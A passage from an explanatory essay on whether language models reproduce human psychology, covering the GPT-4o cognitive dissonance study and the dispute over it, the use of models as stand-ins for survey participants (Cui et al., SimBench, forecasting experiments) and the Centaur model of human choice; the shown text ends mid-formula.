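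Banaji often hears that a model's bias is "in its training data", as if that excused it. According to the Association for Psychological Science, she and her colleagues found that GPT-4o and people judge the same faces to be untrustworthy or incompetent, which should worry any company that lets a model screen job applicants. She also doubts that the training data always explains the bias. Her group asked an image generator 100 times for a realistic picture of a human, and nearly every time it drew a white man in his thirties with dark hair. She argues that the word "human" in the training data must refer to all sorts of people, so the narrowing has to happen later, although her group can't tell where. The generator may turn a modest majority in its data into nearly all of its output, much as a language model does at a temperature of zero.

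Knowing where a bias came from matters more for fixing it than for deciding whether to worry about it, but outside researchers have limited means of tracing its origin. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* compared answers to health questionnaires when the model could recognize the questionnaire and when it couldn't. Recognition shifted the GPT-4o models' answers a great deal on the mental health questionnaires and little on one about drinking. The reasoning model o1 showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI's training data and reward systems are proprietary, so the researchers couldn't connect the difference to any particular training choice. The practical argument gives companies a good reason to run such tests, but Feuillade-Montixi's larger aim of explaining how training governs imitation would require someone with access to the training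 data and reward systems.

### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

The boldest claim about a model itself comes from an experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are thought to feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory in 1957, used the example of smokers who learn that smoking is dangerous. Instead of quitting, they may question the evidence or recall a grandmother who still smokes at 90.

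Psychologists often study dissonance by getting people to argue against their own views. Someone who opposes government-funded health insurance might agree, as a favor to the researcher, to write an essay supporting it, and afterwards like the idea a little more. The change is larger when the writers believe they could have refused, and in some experiments it appears only then. Writers who were ordered to write the essay can explain it as following orders.

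In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran, Banaji and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o this kind of task. In the first study, the model wrote 50 essays in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control. For the Putin essays, the researchers gave it a free choice of which kind to write but added that one kind would be more useful to them. GPT-4o then rated Putin on four seven-point questions, including his overall leadership and his effect on Russia. The researchers told it that the rating was an unrelated task and that it should ignore the essay and draw on its broad knowledge.

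GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after writing a favorable essay about him than after writing a hostile one, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 3.8. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The 3.8 may overstate the shift, because repeated answers from one network tend to vary less than answers from different people, and a smaller spread makes d bigger. But the shift was also large on the original rating scale. The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that in the second study, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a favorable essay than after choosing to write a hostile one, and his impact on Russia two points higher.

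That second study, with 900 conversations, tested whether choice mattered. In half of them, the researchers gave the model the same nominal choice as before, and in the other half they ordered it to write one kind of essay. They had predicted that the choice would make no difference to GPT-4o, because a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. The table shows the average rating of Putin in each of the six groups of 150 conversations, in standard deviations from the overall average.

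| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favor of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution (control) | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap, in favor minus against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

The averages come from Lehr and colleagues, and the last row shows the difference between them. Offering a choice widened the gap by about a third. Compared with the control essays, it moved the averages by nearly equal amounts in both directions, an extra 0.29 upwards and 0.27 downwards. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and favorability. Taking those ratings into account barely changed the result. The Harvard Gazette reports that essays about the leaders of China and Egypt showed the same pattern.

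Yet about three-quarters of the gap appeared even when the network was given no choice, a condition in which human experiments typically find little change. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that the network has a general tendency to continue in the tone of the preceding text, and that a more human-like response adds to it. They call the general tendency a context window effect, after the text that the network can take into account when it predicts the next token. Their case for the human-like response rests on the remaining quarter of the gap.

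They then argue that all theories of dissonance assume a self that "my attitude" and "my choice" refer to, so if choice alters the effect in GPT-4o, the model must have something that serves the same function, a "functional analog of humanlike selfhood". They don't claim that the model is conscious or feels discomfort, and they think the most likely explanation is that it mimics human characteristics.

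### The dispute over the context window

The preprint's title used the term "cognitive consistency" for the result, and the journal version of *Kernels of Selfhood* used "cognitive dissonance" instead. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, the psychologists Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected to both words of the newer term. They argued that context effects can't be contrasted with some other explanation, because everything in a prompt, including the wording about choice, affects a model through its context window. Models also react strongly to trivial changes in format and phrasing, and nobody would infer a self from those reactions.

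Cummins and colleagues tested their second objection with an experiment. If GPT-4o is adjusting its attitudes to fit its own behavior, its ratings should depend on who wrote the essay. They repeated the first study three times, with the model writing the essay in some conversations and the user supplying it in others. They used the ordinary chat page, then the API, and finally a single block of text with labels for the supposed speakers. In every version, the ratings of Putin shifted in the direction of the essay, even when the user had supplied it.

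*Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) rejects the charge of anthropomorphism because the original team had written of mimicry from the start and had denied that the results show sentience. It also presents new data that the team says invalidate the critics' evidence, and it stands by the description of GPT-4o's dissonance as "alarmingly humanlike".

The exchange settled less than its tone suggests. Neither side thinks that GPT-4o feels anything, and both accept that an essay already in the conversation can pull later ratings towards it. The first study alone is therefore no evidence of a self, as Lehr and colleagues had more or less said. But Cummins and colleagues repeated only the study in which every Putin prompt offered a choice, so their experiments can't explain why offering a choice widened the gap. Their first objection does cover this effect, but it is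 an argument about what the finding could mean, not a test of its cause.

The original experiment doesn't isolate the cause either. The prompt that offered a choice also politely explained what the researchers needed, while the other was an outright demand. Raters may have taught an assistant to respond differently to the two tones. Or the network may have learned from human writing that people who freely take a position tend to stick to it, and given its character the same tendency. That would produce the effect of choice whether or not the network contains anything like a self.

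The last explanation is very close to Dearnaley's. His argument would have correctly predicted the direction of the result, which the researchers got wrong despite knowing the dissonance literature well. The finding is still interesting under this explanation, because if GPT-4o learned the pattern from text, then text contains more of human psychology than specialists had assumed. Lehr told the Harvard Gazette that nobody knew dissonance was embedded in language the way prejudices about social groups are.

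Other models don't necessarily pick it up, or at least don't show it in every setting. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play participants with individual biographies in three classic experiments. The participants chose between items in one, told someone that a boring task was fun in another, and faced the prospect of eating a worm in the third. With no further guidance, the characters' attitudes didn't change in any of the experiments.

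The expected changes appeared only when Matyas and colleagues made the model work through steps taken from a psychological theory. For Festinger's theory, the model had to list the character's attitudes and beliefs, look for contradictions, note any discomfort and choose a way to relieve it. The simulations still needed a good deal of manual adjustment. For example, starting every participant in the same café caused unplanned conflicts in characters who wouldn't have wanted to be there. Both the model and the procedure differed from those in the Putin study, so the null result doesn't overturn that study's result. But anyone who thinks dissonance was bound to appear in GPT-4o should be able to explain why plain role play with Gemma 2 didn't produce it.

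## The case for models as stand-ins for human participants

For anyone who only wants a forecast, accurate imitation is itself the informative result, because a model that reliably does what people do can predict their answers to questions they haven't yet been asked. The health agency with its two leaflets doesn't need to know whether GPT-4o has anything like a self, or why Gemma 2's characters kept their attitudes.

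It can also do so cheaply. Nautilus mentions a study that spent $2,125 on exploratory research with models, against an estimated $375,000 with human participants. At that price, a researcher could test fifty versions of a message on a model and pay people to read only the few that look best. The saving is worthless if the model picks the wrong few, so supporters of silicon sampling have put much of their effort into measuring fidelity.

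### Early results

The idea took its present form in 2023, in *Out of One, Many*. The political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues gave GPT-3 short self-descriptions based on real respondents to American surveys, with details such as age, race and party. They then compared its political answers with the respondents' to test for what they called algorithmic fidelity. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) explained the term as a measure of how well the relationships among ideas, attitudes and contexts in a model reflect those in a human population. A faithful model must therefore reproduce differences between groups as well as overall averages. If churchgoers in the survey are more conservative than other people of the same age, the simulated churchgoers should be too.

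In the same year, Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, although later tests with reworded scenarios cast doubt on how much that figure means. The psychologist Igor Grossmann told Axios that engineers try to remove bias so that a model represents "the world that should be". This was an early worry about using models as stand-ins for people, because a stand-in has to represent the world as it is.

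### Seventy survey experiments

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the largest test of forecasting so far. It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, meaning that they had recorded their plans before collecting data. This matters because researchers who choose their analysis afterwards can report noise as a finding, and the model's predictions would then be compared with an effect that doesn't exist.

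Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, one of the messages from the experiment and the survey question, and had it estimate the respondent's answer. They repeated this for many respondents and used the difference in average answers between conditions as the predicted effect of the message. In a 2024 draft of the study, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers.

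GPT-4's training text might have included some of the experiments, so recall could explain such a result. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted by the date when that text ended. The correlation remained high (0.90 in the draft). The training text probably described similar experiments, but GPT-4 can't have been repeating these results. The agency with the untested leaflets is in much the same position, so this is the most encouraging finding for it. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) describes another case where GPT-4 can't have recalled the answers, because it made its predictions months before anyone answered the questions.

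GPT-4 did worse on a second collection, of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments, such as dozens of messages encouraging vaccination, in a single large experiment. The treatments are often similar, which probably makes them harder to rank. But pooled expert forecasts were no better. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had also found that GPT-4 did about as well as specialists in predicting the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so one model's accuracy is weak evidence of another's.

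Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points to two further results of the *Nature* study. Combined forecasts from GPT-4 and humans were more accurate than either alone, which suggests that GPT-4 and humans make somewhat different mistakes. GPT-4's estimates of the effects were also about twice as large as the real ones.

### Effects that people don't show

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) had GPT-4 take part in experiments rather than forecast their results. They chose 154 experiments in which people had read a scenario and responded to it, all from five leading psychology and management journals. Each prompt told GPT-4 to imagine being a participant, gave it the scenario, worded as closely to the original as possible, and asked for its ratings. The researchers collected one and a half times as many responses as there had been human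 participants, then ran the original statistical analysis. The published version covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*.

The three models reproduced between 73 and 81 percent of the main effects, counting an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and had the same direction as in people. They reproduced interactions, where the size of one effect depends on something else, less often. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives the range as 46 to 63 percent. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found a wider gap in media research, with 76 percent of main effects reproduced (84 of 111) and 27 percent of interactions. Interactions are also harder to reproduce with people, but they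 matter to the agency if it wants to know whether a leaflet that persuades older people will put off younger ones.

The success rates look less impressive beside another figure. Where the human experiments had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68 to 83 percent of cases. A rough calculation from the 2024 draft, which tested only GPT-4, shows how much this matters. Of the main effects, 76.7 percent were significant in people and 86.5 percent in GPT-4. For the effects that people didn't show, GPT-4's rate was 71.6 percent. It follows that GPT-4 gave a significant result, sometimes in the wrong direction, for about 91 percent of the effects that people did show:

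(0.865 − 0.233 × 0.716) / 0.767 ≈ 0.91.

If a researcher learns only that GPT-4 shows a significant effect, the chance that people had shown one too barely rises, from 77 percent to about 81 percent (0.767 × 0.91 / 0.865).

Cui and colleagues point out that some of the human null results may be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect. Statistical significance is a poor test for a model anyway, because it depends partly on the number of replies, and anyone can easily generate more. The direction of the effect was more useful. GPT-4's main effects went in the same direction as the human ones 81 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

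The model's odds of reproducing an effect fell by about three-quarters when a study involved race or ethnicity, and by nearly half when it involved ethical or moral topics. Li Ning, who led the team, told Tsinghua University that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. This looks like a result of post-training, though Cui and colleagues had no base models to compare.

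### Good correlations and wrong sizes

Forecasts can correlate well with real effects and still be twice as large. Suppose that four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1, because it measures only how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Doubling every prediction, or adding ten to it, doesn't change the correlation. An agency using these predictions would still choose the best message, but when deciding whether that message is worth the cost of printing, it would expect a gain of 8 points instead of 4.

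In the 2024 draft by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4's errors went in both directions. The human result lay below the 95 percent interval around GPT-4's result for 52 percent of the main effects, above it for 29 percent, and inside it for 19 percent. Shrinking every prediction by the same factor, for example by halving them all, would therefore improve many of them but make a good number worse.

Too little spread in a model's replies is a separate problem because it inflates standardized measures such as Cohen's d. If two groups of people give average ratings of 4.0 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardized effect is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. If a model gives the same averages but its replies have a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, which is fifteen times too large.

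In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known experiments on large human samples. They used four models and collected 1,000 replies per condition. At low temperatures, 12 effect sizes were above 4 and one reached 21.6, while none in the human project was above 2. Raising the temperature usually made the effects smaller, but at the highest setting two of the models gave usable replies for only 5 of the 14 studies. Temperature adds random variation, whereas people disagree because they differ in age, experience, temperament and much else.

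Saynova and colleagues were more successful in their aim of spotting findings that wouldn't hold up. The models rarely supported a finding that had failed in Many Labs 2. This seems to conflict with the many false alarms in Cui and colleagues' study, but only five of the 14 findings had failed, so it would be unwise to rely on this result.

### SimBench

Most of these tests check whether a model gets an effect right, but in *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) check whether it can predict how a whole group's answers divide among the options. They put 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries, into a single multiple-choice format and tested 45 models.

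Their score compares the model's prediction with a guess that gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

Here P is the distribution of human answers, Q the model's prediction and U the even guess. TVD, or total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even guess scores 0, and anything worse is negative. (Hu and colleagues actually divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, since the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

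The disease outbreak problem can illustrate the scoring, although SimBench doesn't collect answers this way. In the gain wording, 72 percent of the students took the sure option, so an even guess is off by 22 points. GPT-4.1 took it every time, so it is off by 28 points and scores −27. In the loss wording, 22 percent of the students and 38 percent of GPT-4.1's answers took the sure option. GPT-4.1 is therefore off by 16 points, compared with 28 for an even guess, and scores 43. GPT-4.1 showed the framing effect in the right direction, but in the gain wording an even guess was closer to the students' answers.

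SimBench avoids this problem by asking assistants to state percentages, such as 70 for one option and 30 for the other. The model then forecasts the group's answers, so no single character has to stand for everyone in it. Hu and colleagues found that asking for percentages worked much better than using the probabilities of the answer tokens.

Even so, the best score was 40.8, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That closes about two-fifths of the distance between an even guess and the real answers. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and scores rose with model size, so newer models may well do better. Letting the models reason at greater length didn't help. The overall average also hides enormous differences between tasks:

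| Dataset | Human answers to predict | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | American opinion surveys | 67.2 |
| OSPsychBig5 | Personality questionnaire | 51.2 |
| Afrobarometer | Opinion surveys in African countries | 47.8 |
| Latinobarómetro | Opinion surveys in Latin America | 19.6 |
| Choices13k | Choices between gambles | 5.5 |
| OSPsychMACH | Questionnaire on manipulative attitudes | −9.2 |
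| Jester | Ratings of jokes | −19.2 |
| MoralMachine | Moral dilemmas | −38.2 |

The scores come from Hu and colleagues, who conclude that models predict what people say about themselves better than what people choose. The low score for gambles fits the poor match that Ge and colleagues found. A result on one set of moral questions also doesn't carry over to the next. The same model scored 70.7 on MoralMachineClassic, a companion set of dilemmas.

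SimBench also helps to explain the missing spread. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with the assistants made from them. Where people largely agreed, post-training improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divided questions the base models did better. Base models and assistants scored equally at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means the answers split evenly. With two options, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24, so the outbreak problem is close to this point in both wordings.

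This happens because the two kinds of training reward different things. A base model's penalty is lowest when its answers match the human split. An assistant gets more reward the more often it gives the answer raters like best, though developers limit how far it can move from the base model. In the standard mathematical treatment, the reward multiplies the odds of the preferred answer. If the base model favors that answer 72 to 28, a multiplier of 10 moves the assistant to about 96 to 4. Post-training still helps on balance because it also makes the assistant better at following instructions.

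Asking models to simulate a particular kind of person made their predictions worse. The score fell by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they were, 5 for political groups, and little more than 1 for men or women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so these losses are probably near the upper limit. Still, differences between groups are what Argyle and colleagues had hoped to capture.

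### What stand-ins can't be asked

In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, the psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri say they think models are more likely to narrow research than to widen it beyond the usual participants, who are mostly Western and well educated. Even if models scored better, investing in them as stand-ins could entrench the practices that make research narrow, while giving scientists the impression that their findings hold more widely than they do.

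The design of the fidelity tests supports their concern. Cui and colleagues left out experiments that depended on participants' own experiences, bodily measurements, observed behavior, long periods or group work. SimBench includes only self-contained questions in English with fixed answers. These choices were sensible because a language model can't do the rest. But if stand-ins make one kind of study almost free, scientists will be tempted to do more of that kind, and success on text scenarios will be easy to mistake for success in predicting human behavior more generally.

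In an earlier article, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Messeri and Crockett called the likely outcome a scientific monoculture, in which some methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the others. They told Scientific American that scientists risk "producing more while understanding less". A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls their critique of stand-ins "correct but incomplete" and argues that language models can also make it easier to study diverse groups of real people. That is a good reason to use the models as research tools, but it doesn't answer the objection to using them as stand-ins.

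Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, offer the fullest defence. They accept that the models' answers are too uniform. In one game, players ask for between 11 and 20 points and earn a bonus for asking for one less than their opponent. Models nearly always ask for 19 or 20, while people's requests vary widely, with a median of 17. They also accept that models flatter users, misrepresent some groups, may reach human-like answers by processes unlike ours, and may fail outside familiar settings. They think researchers can work on all of these problems.

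Some of their remedies go against what developers normally want. About 90 percent of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies are men, so a model that assumes equal numbers of men and women, as an assistant designed to be fair might, simulates executives badly. Anthis and colleagues want researchers to reduce only the biases that make a simulation less accurate. They also suggest asking a model to predict as an expert instead of playing a participant, and giving it much richer information about each person. In one project they cite, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted the participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

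They recommend stand-ins for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. Given how many false alarms Cui and colleagues recorded, this is the right use for them. But researchers also use pilot studies to decide what not to pursue. A laboratory that screened its ideas with GPT-4 would drop about a quarter of the effects that people showed, and a larger share of those about race. Nobody would find out, because the dropped ideas would never be tested on people. This is a small, practical form of the narrowing that Crockett and Messeri fear, and a laboratory could guard against it by also testing a few of the rejected ideas on people.

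### Mixing people and predictions

A more cautious approach keeps the human participants and uses the model to get more out of them. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study several ways of doing this. In the simplest version, the researcher has the model predict a very large number of answers, asks a smaller number of real people, and measures how far the predictions for those people were off. The estimate is then

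average prediction + average of (real answer − prediction).

If the model is consistently wrong by half a point, the second term removes that error. The estimate's accuracy therefore comes from the human data, and the model can only reduce the noise.

How much the model reduces the noise depends on how well it predicts individuals. If the researcher weights the predictions optimally and they are free, the number of participants needed falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predicted and real answers within a condition. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce the number by about half, but 0.3 would reduce it by only 9 percent. The high correlations in the *Nature* study can't be used to estimate ρ because they concern average effects across experiments, and a model can rank messages well without predicting which reader will like which one.

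Models are still weak at predicting individuals, despite the promising interview project. In September 2026, Gupta reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins" (models set up to answer as particular people) didn't yet reproduce those people's views in a new study. Anthis had said in Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico* (2025) that another year of work could bring substantial improvements if other researchers joined in.

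### "If the imitation is accurate"

Dearnaley's claim that human-like results were bound to appear holds only if the imitation is accurate, and for most experiments nobody knew beforehand whether it was. In the study by Cui and colleagues, the models failed to show between 19 and 27 percent of the main effects that people showed, and they usually showed an effect where people showed none. The word "obviously" is close to fair for the direction in which a written message moves American opinion, but not for the way people divide over a set of gambles, where the best model on SimBench barely beat a guess that they would divide evenly.

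The check on unpublished studies gives supporters of stand-ins good grounds for trusting GPT-4's ranking of new messages in American surveys. But to study a different population, or choices rather than opinions, they would first need to collect responses from some people.

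## The case for models as theories of the human mind

A psychologist who wants to explain people's answers, not only predict them, might draw two conclusions from language models. The modest one is that a learner can pick up a human-like behavior from text alone, which would be a problem for any theory that says the behavior requires a body, a social life or an inborn faculty. The ambitious one is that a model that predicts people well enough works the way people do.

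### What text alone can teach

*In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) makes the modest claim that language models can serve as baselines for how much a learner could get from language alone, because they have no senses and nobody builds knowledge of grammar or of the world into them before training. Such baselines could help test Noam Chomsky's argument that children must be born with some knowledge of language because the speech they hear is too poor to account for what they end up knowing. If a network learns grammar from roughly as much language as a child hears, that speech can't be as poor as Chomsky claimed.

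A similar dispute concerns theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and believe. Some researchers think evolution gave humans a specialized module for it. Others think children acquire it at least partly through language, by learning to use words such as "know" and "believe".

Psychologists often use a false-belief story to test whether someone can track another person's beliefs. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a coat pocket. The person being tested is asked where Anna will look when she comes back. The right answer is the drawer, and giving it requires separating Anna's belief from the facts. In a control version, Anna watches Ben move the keys, so the right answer is the pocket. With a language model, a researcher can end the story at "Anna looks for her keys in the" and compare the probabilities of "drawer" and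 "pocket". If "drawer" is more likely when Anna was out of the room than when she watched, the model's predictions depend on what Anna knows.

Trott and colleagues gave GPT-3 and human participants a false-belief task. GPT-3's answers depended on what the character knew, though less than people's did. The researchers consider two interpretations. GPT-3 may have had the beginnings of a theory of mind, or the result may be evidence against the task, since a test that a text predictor can partly pass may not measure reasoning about minds at all. Either interpretation matters to psychologists, who have used such tasks with children for decades.

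GPT-3's partial success is more informative than its shortfall for the dispute about inborn modules. The success suggests that language carries enough information to produce some of the human pattern. The shortfall doesn't show that the rest comes from a module, by Ong's reasoning about existence proofs.

The argument has limits even when a model succeeds completely. In the grammar example, Trott specified that the network should learn from a realistic amount of language for a child. GPT-3 doesn't meet this condition because it was trained on far more words than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Its success shows that the information is in the text, but a child might still be unable to extract it from the much smaller amount of language children encounter.

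Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, points out that a network's design and training objective incline it towards some patterns over others, as evolution has inclined the brain. These leanings are not a module for reasoning about minds, so a network's success at such reasoning would still count against the view that it requires a specialized module. It wouldn't show that a learner can do without any built-in leanings.

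The hardest limit to overcome is that people with bodies and social lives wrote the text. A network that learns from it shows that a learner can get some knowledge secondhand, but not that anyone could have first acquired that knowledge without seeing, touching or living among others. Lin draws a parallel with people blind from birth, who can infer a good deal about what animals look like, though their ideas don't fully match those of sighted people, particularly about color. Lin takes this as a sign of how much a learner without senses misses. The same evidence also shows that people can learn about appearances without sight, and a language model could help to estimate how much of that knowledge comes from language.

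### Centaur

The ambitious claim needs a model that predicts people's behavior across many kinds of task, and the best-known candidate is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They also assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments transcribed in plain English, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. For a slot machine task, it gives the rules, then lists which machine the participant chose each time and how many points they won.

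The researchers kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original total. They computed the training loss only on the tokens that recorded a participant's choice, so training did not reward better prediction of the instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants, then tested it on the rest and on experiments outside the collection. They compared it with Llama without the extra training and with a set of cognitive models. A cognitive model here is a set of equations that psychologists wrote for one kind of task, such as prospect theory for gambles. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a model assigned to the choice a person made, so lower is better.

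| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Learning which of three options pays best | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The scores come from Binz and colleagues. Centaur's penalty of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of 64 percent for the choice the person made, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models and 56 percent for Llama. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

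The first row is what we would expect from Dearnaley's argument, since Centaur was trained to predict people's choices. Two other results were much less certain beforehand. Llama, without this training, predicted choices nearly as well as equations that psychologists had designed for the tasks. Centaur also kept its advantage over Llama on unfamiliar tasks, including later ones on which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

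The cognitive models' scores on unfamiliar tasks deserve less weight. In the second row, the equations used settings fitted to people in the original version of the task. In the third row, the score of 0.98 is only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing at random among three options. The equations transferred badly, but a psychologist would normally fit them to the new task first.

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play through three experiments with its own earlier choices in the text instead of a person's. One was the two-step task, in which the player picks one of two spaceships, then picks an alien who may hand over treasure on the planet where the ship lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other. Suppose a ship makes one of its rare trips and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will choose the same ship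 again, while one who considers where each ship usually goes will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. Some people mostly use the first strategy, some mostly use the second, and others mix the two. Centaur's simulated players varied in the same way, so it had learned more than how people behave on average.

The most striking evidence for a shared mechanism came from brain scans. The researchers used the numbers inside the network at each point in the two-step task to predict brain activity in 94 people who had played it. Centaur's internal numbers predicted the activity better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second dataset, from people reading short sentences, Centaur's extra training improved the correlation by only 0.007.

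Binz and colleagues interpret this fairly cautiously. They call a model that predicts behavior in any domain a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and say the next step should be to turn Centaur into such a theory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say in *Not Even Wrong* that the preprint had gone further and presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition.

### Shortcuts in the choice history

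A model could predict choices well without using information about the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) suspected that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models came from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models in some experiments when they removed the task from the text and left only the choices. In other experiments, it did worse than the cognitive models when they removed the choice history instead.

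It's easy to see how this could happen. Imagine a participant who repeats the previous choice four times out of five, for whatever reason. A rule that gives 80 percent to a repeat and 20 percent to a switch has an average penalty of

−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

That is better than the cognitive models' overall average of 0.56, even though the rule has no information about the options or their rewards. Real participants are less regular than this, but a network that reads a person's whole session can also pick up subtler habits.

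Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round. In another they deleted everything except the choices. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when only the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

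Liu and Ding's false instruction is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur predicts what a participant did, and the rest of the transcript shows a participant who often pressed other keys. A careful human reader asked to guess the next key would also conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text on every task, so its predictions depended partly on what Liu and Ding removed. They say that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

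The fullest test so far comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in the way that Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur. Then they removed parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of eight models' predictive ability survived:

R = (log k − penalty with parts removed) / (log k − penalty with the full text).

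Here k is the number of options, and log k is the penalty for a random guess. R is 1 if the removal makes no difference and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

Deleting the instructions left R at 0.84, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little. The models could presumably work out most tasks from the rounds themselves. Oh and Gobet then kept the layout of each round but replaced its content with vague phrases, such as "a shape" for a small white triangle and "some points" for the score. They also cut the instructions to only a list of the permitted answers. R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the choices and that list, R was −0.26.

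The models therefore relied heavily on what participants saw and on the feedback they received. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two tasks they had examined, which had strong sequences, but not for the average experiment. The negative values show that models trained on full transcripts predict poorly when parts of the transcript are missing. They don't measure how much information the choice history contains, because a model trained from the start on choices alone might predict much better.

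Oh and Gobet also shuffled the rounds in two experiments. Shuffling barely changed the predictions when people picked the odd one out of three objects, a task in which the order of the rounds carried no information. It did change them when people chose between smaller sums now and larger sums later, with each offer depending on the previous answer. A model that had learned only generic habits of repetition would be unlikely to show this difference.

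This is a good answer to the charge that such models merely exploit shortcuts, although Oh and Gobet didn't run these tests on Centaur. They still refuse to call their models theories of cognition, since a model can use the same information as a person and process it quite differently.

### The same choices from different mechanisms

Like a digital and an analog clock, two people playing a slot machine can behave identically while working differently. Suppose that the machine pays 4 points, then 8, then 3. One player remembers every payoff and works out the average each time, getting 4, then 6, then 5. Another player remembers only the current estimate and corrects it by a fraction of the error:

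new estimate = old estimate + (payoff − old estimate) / n,

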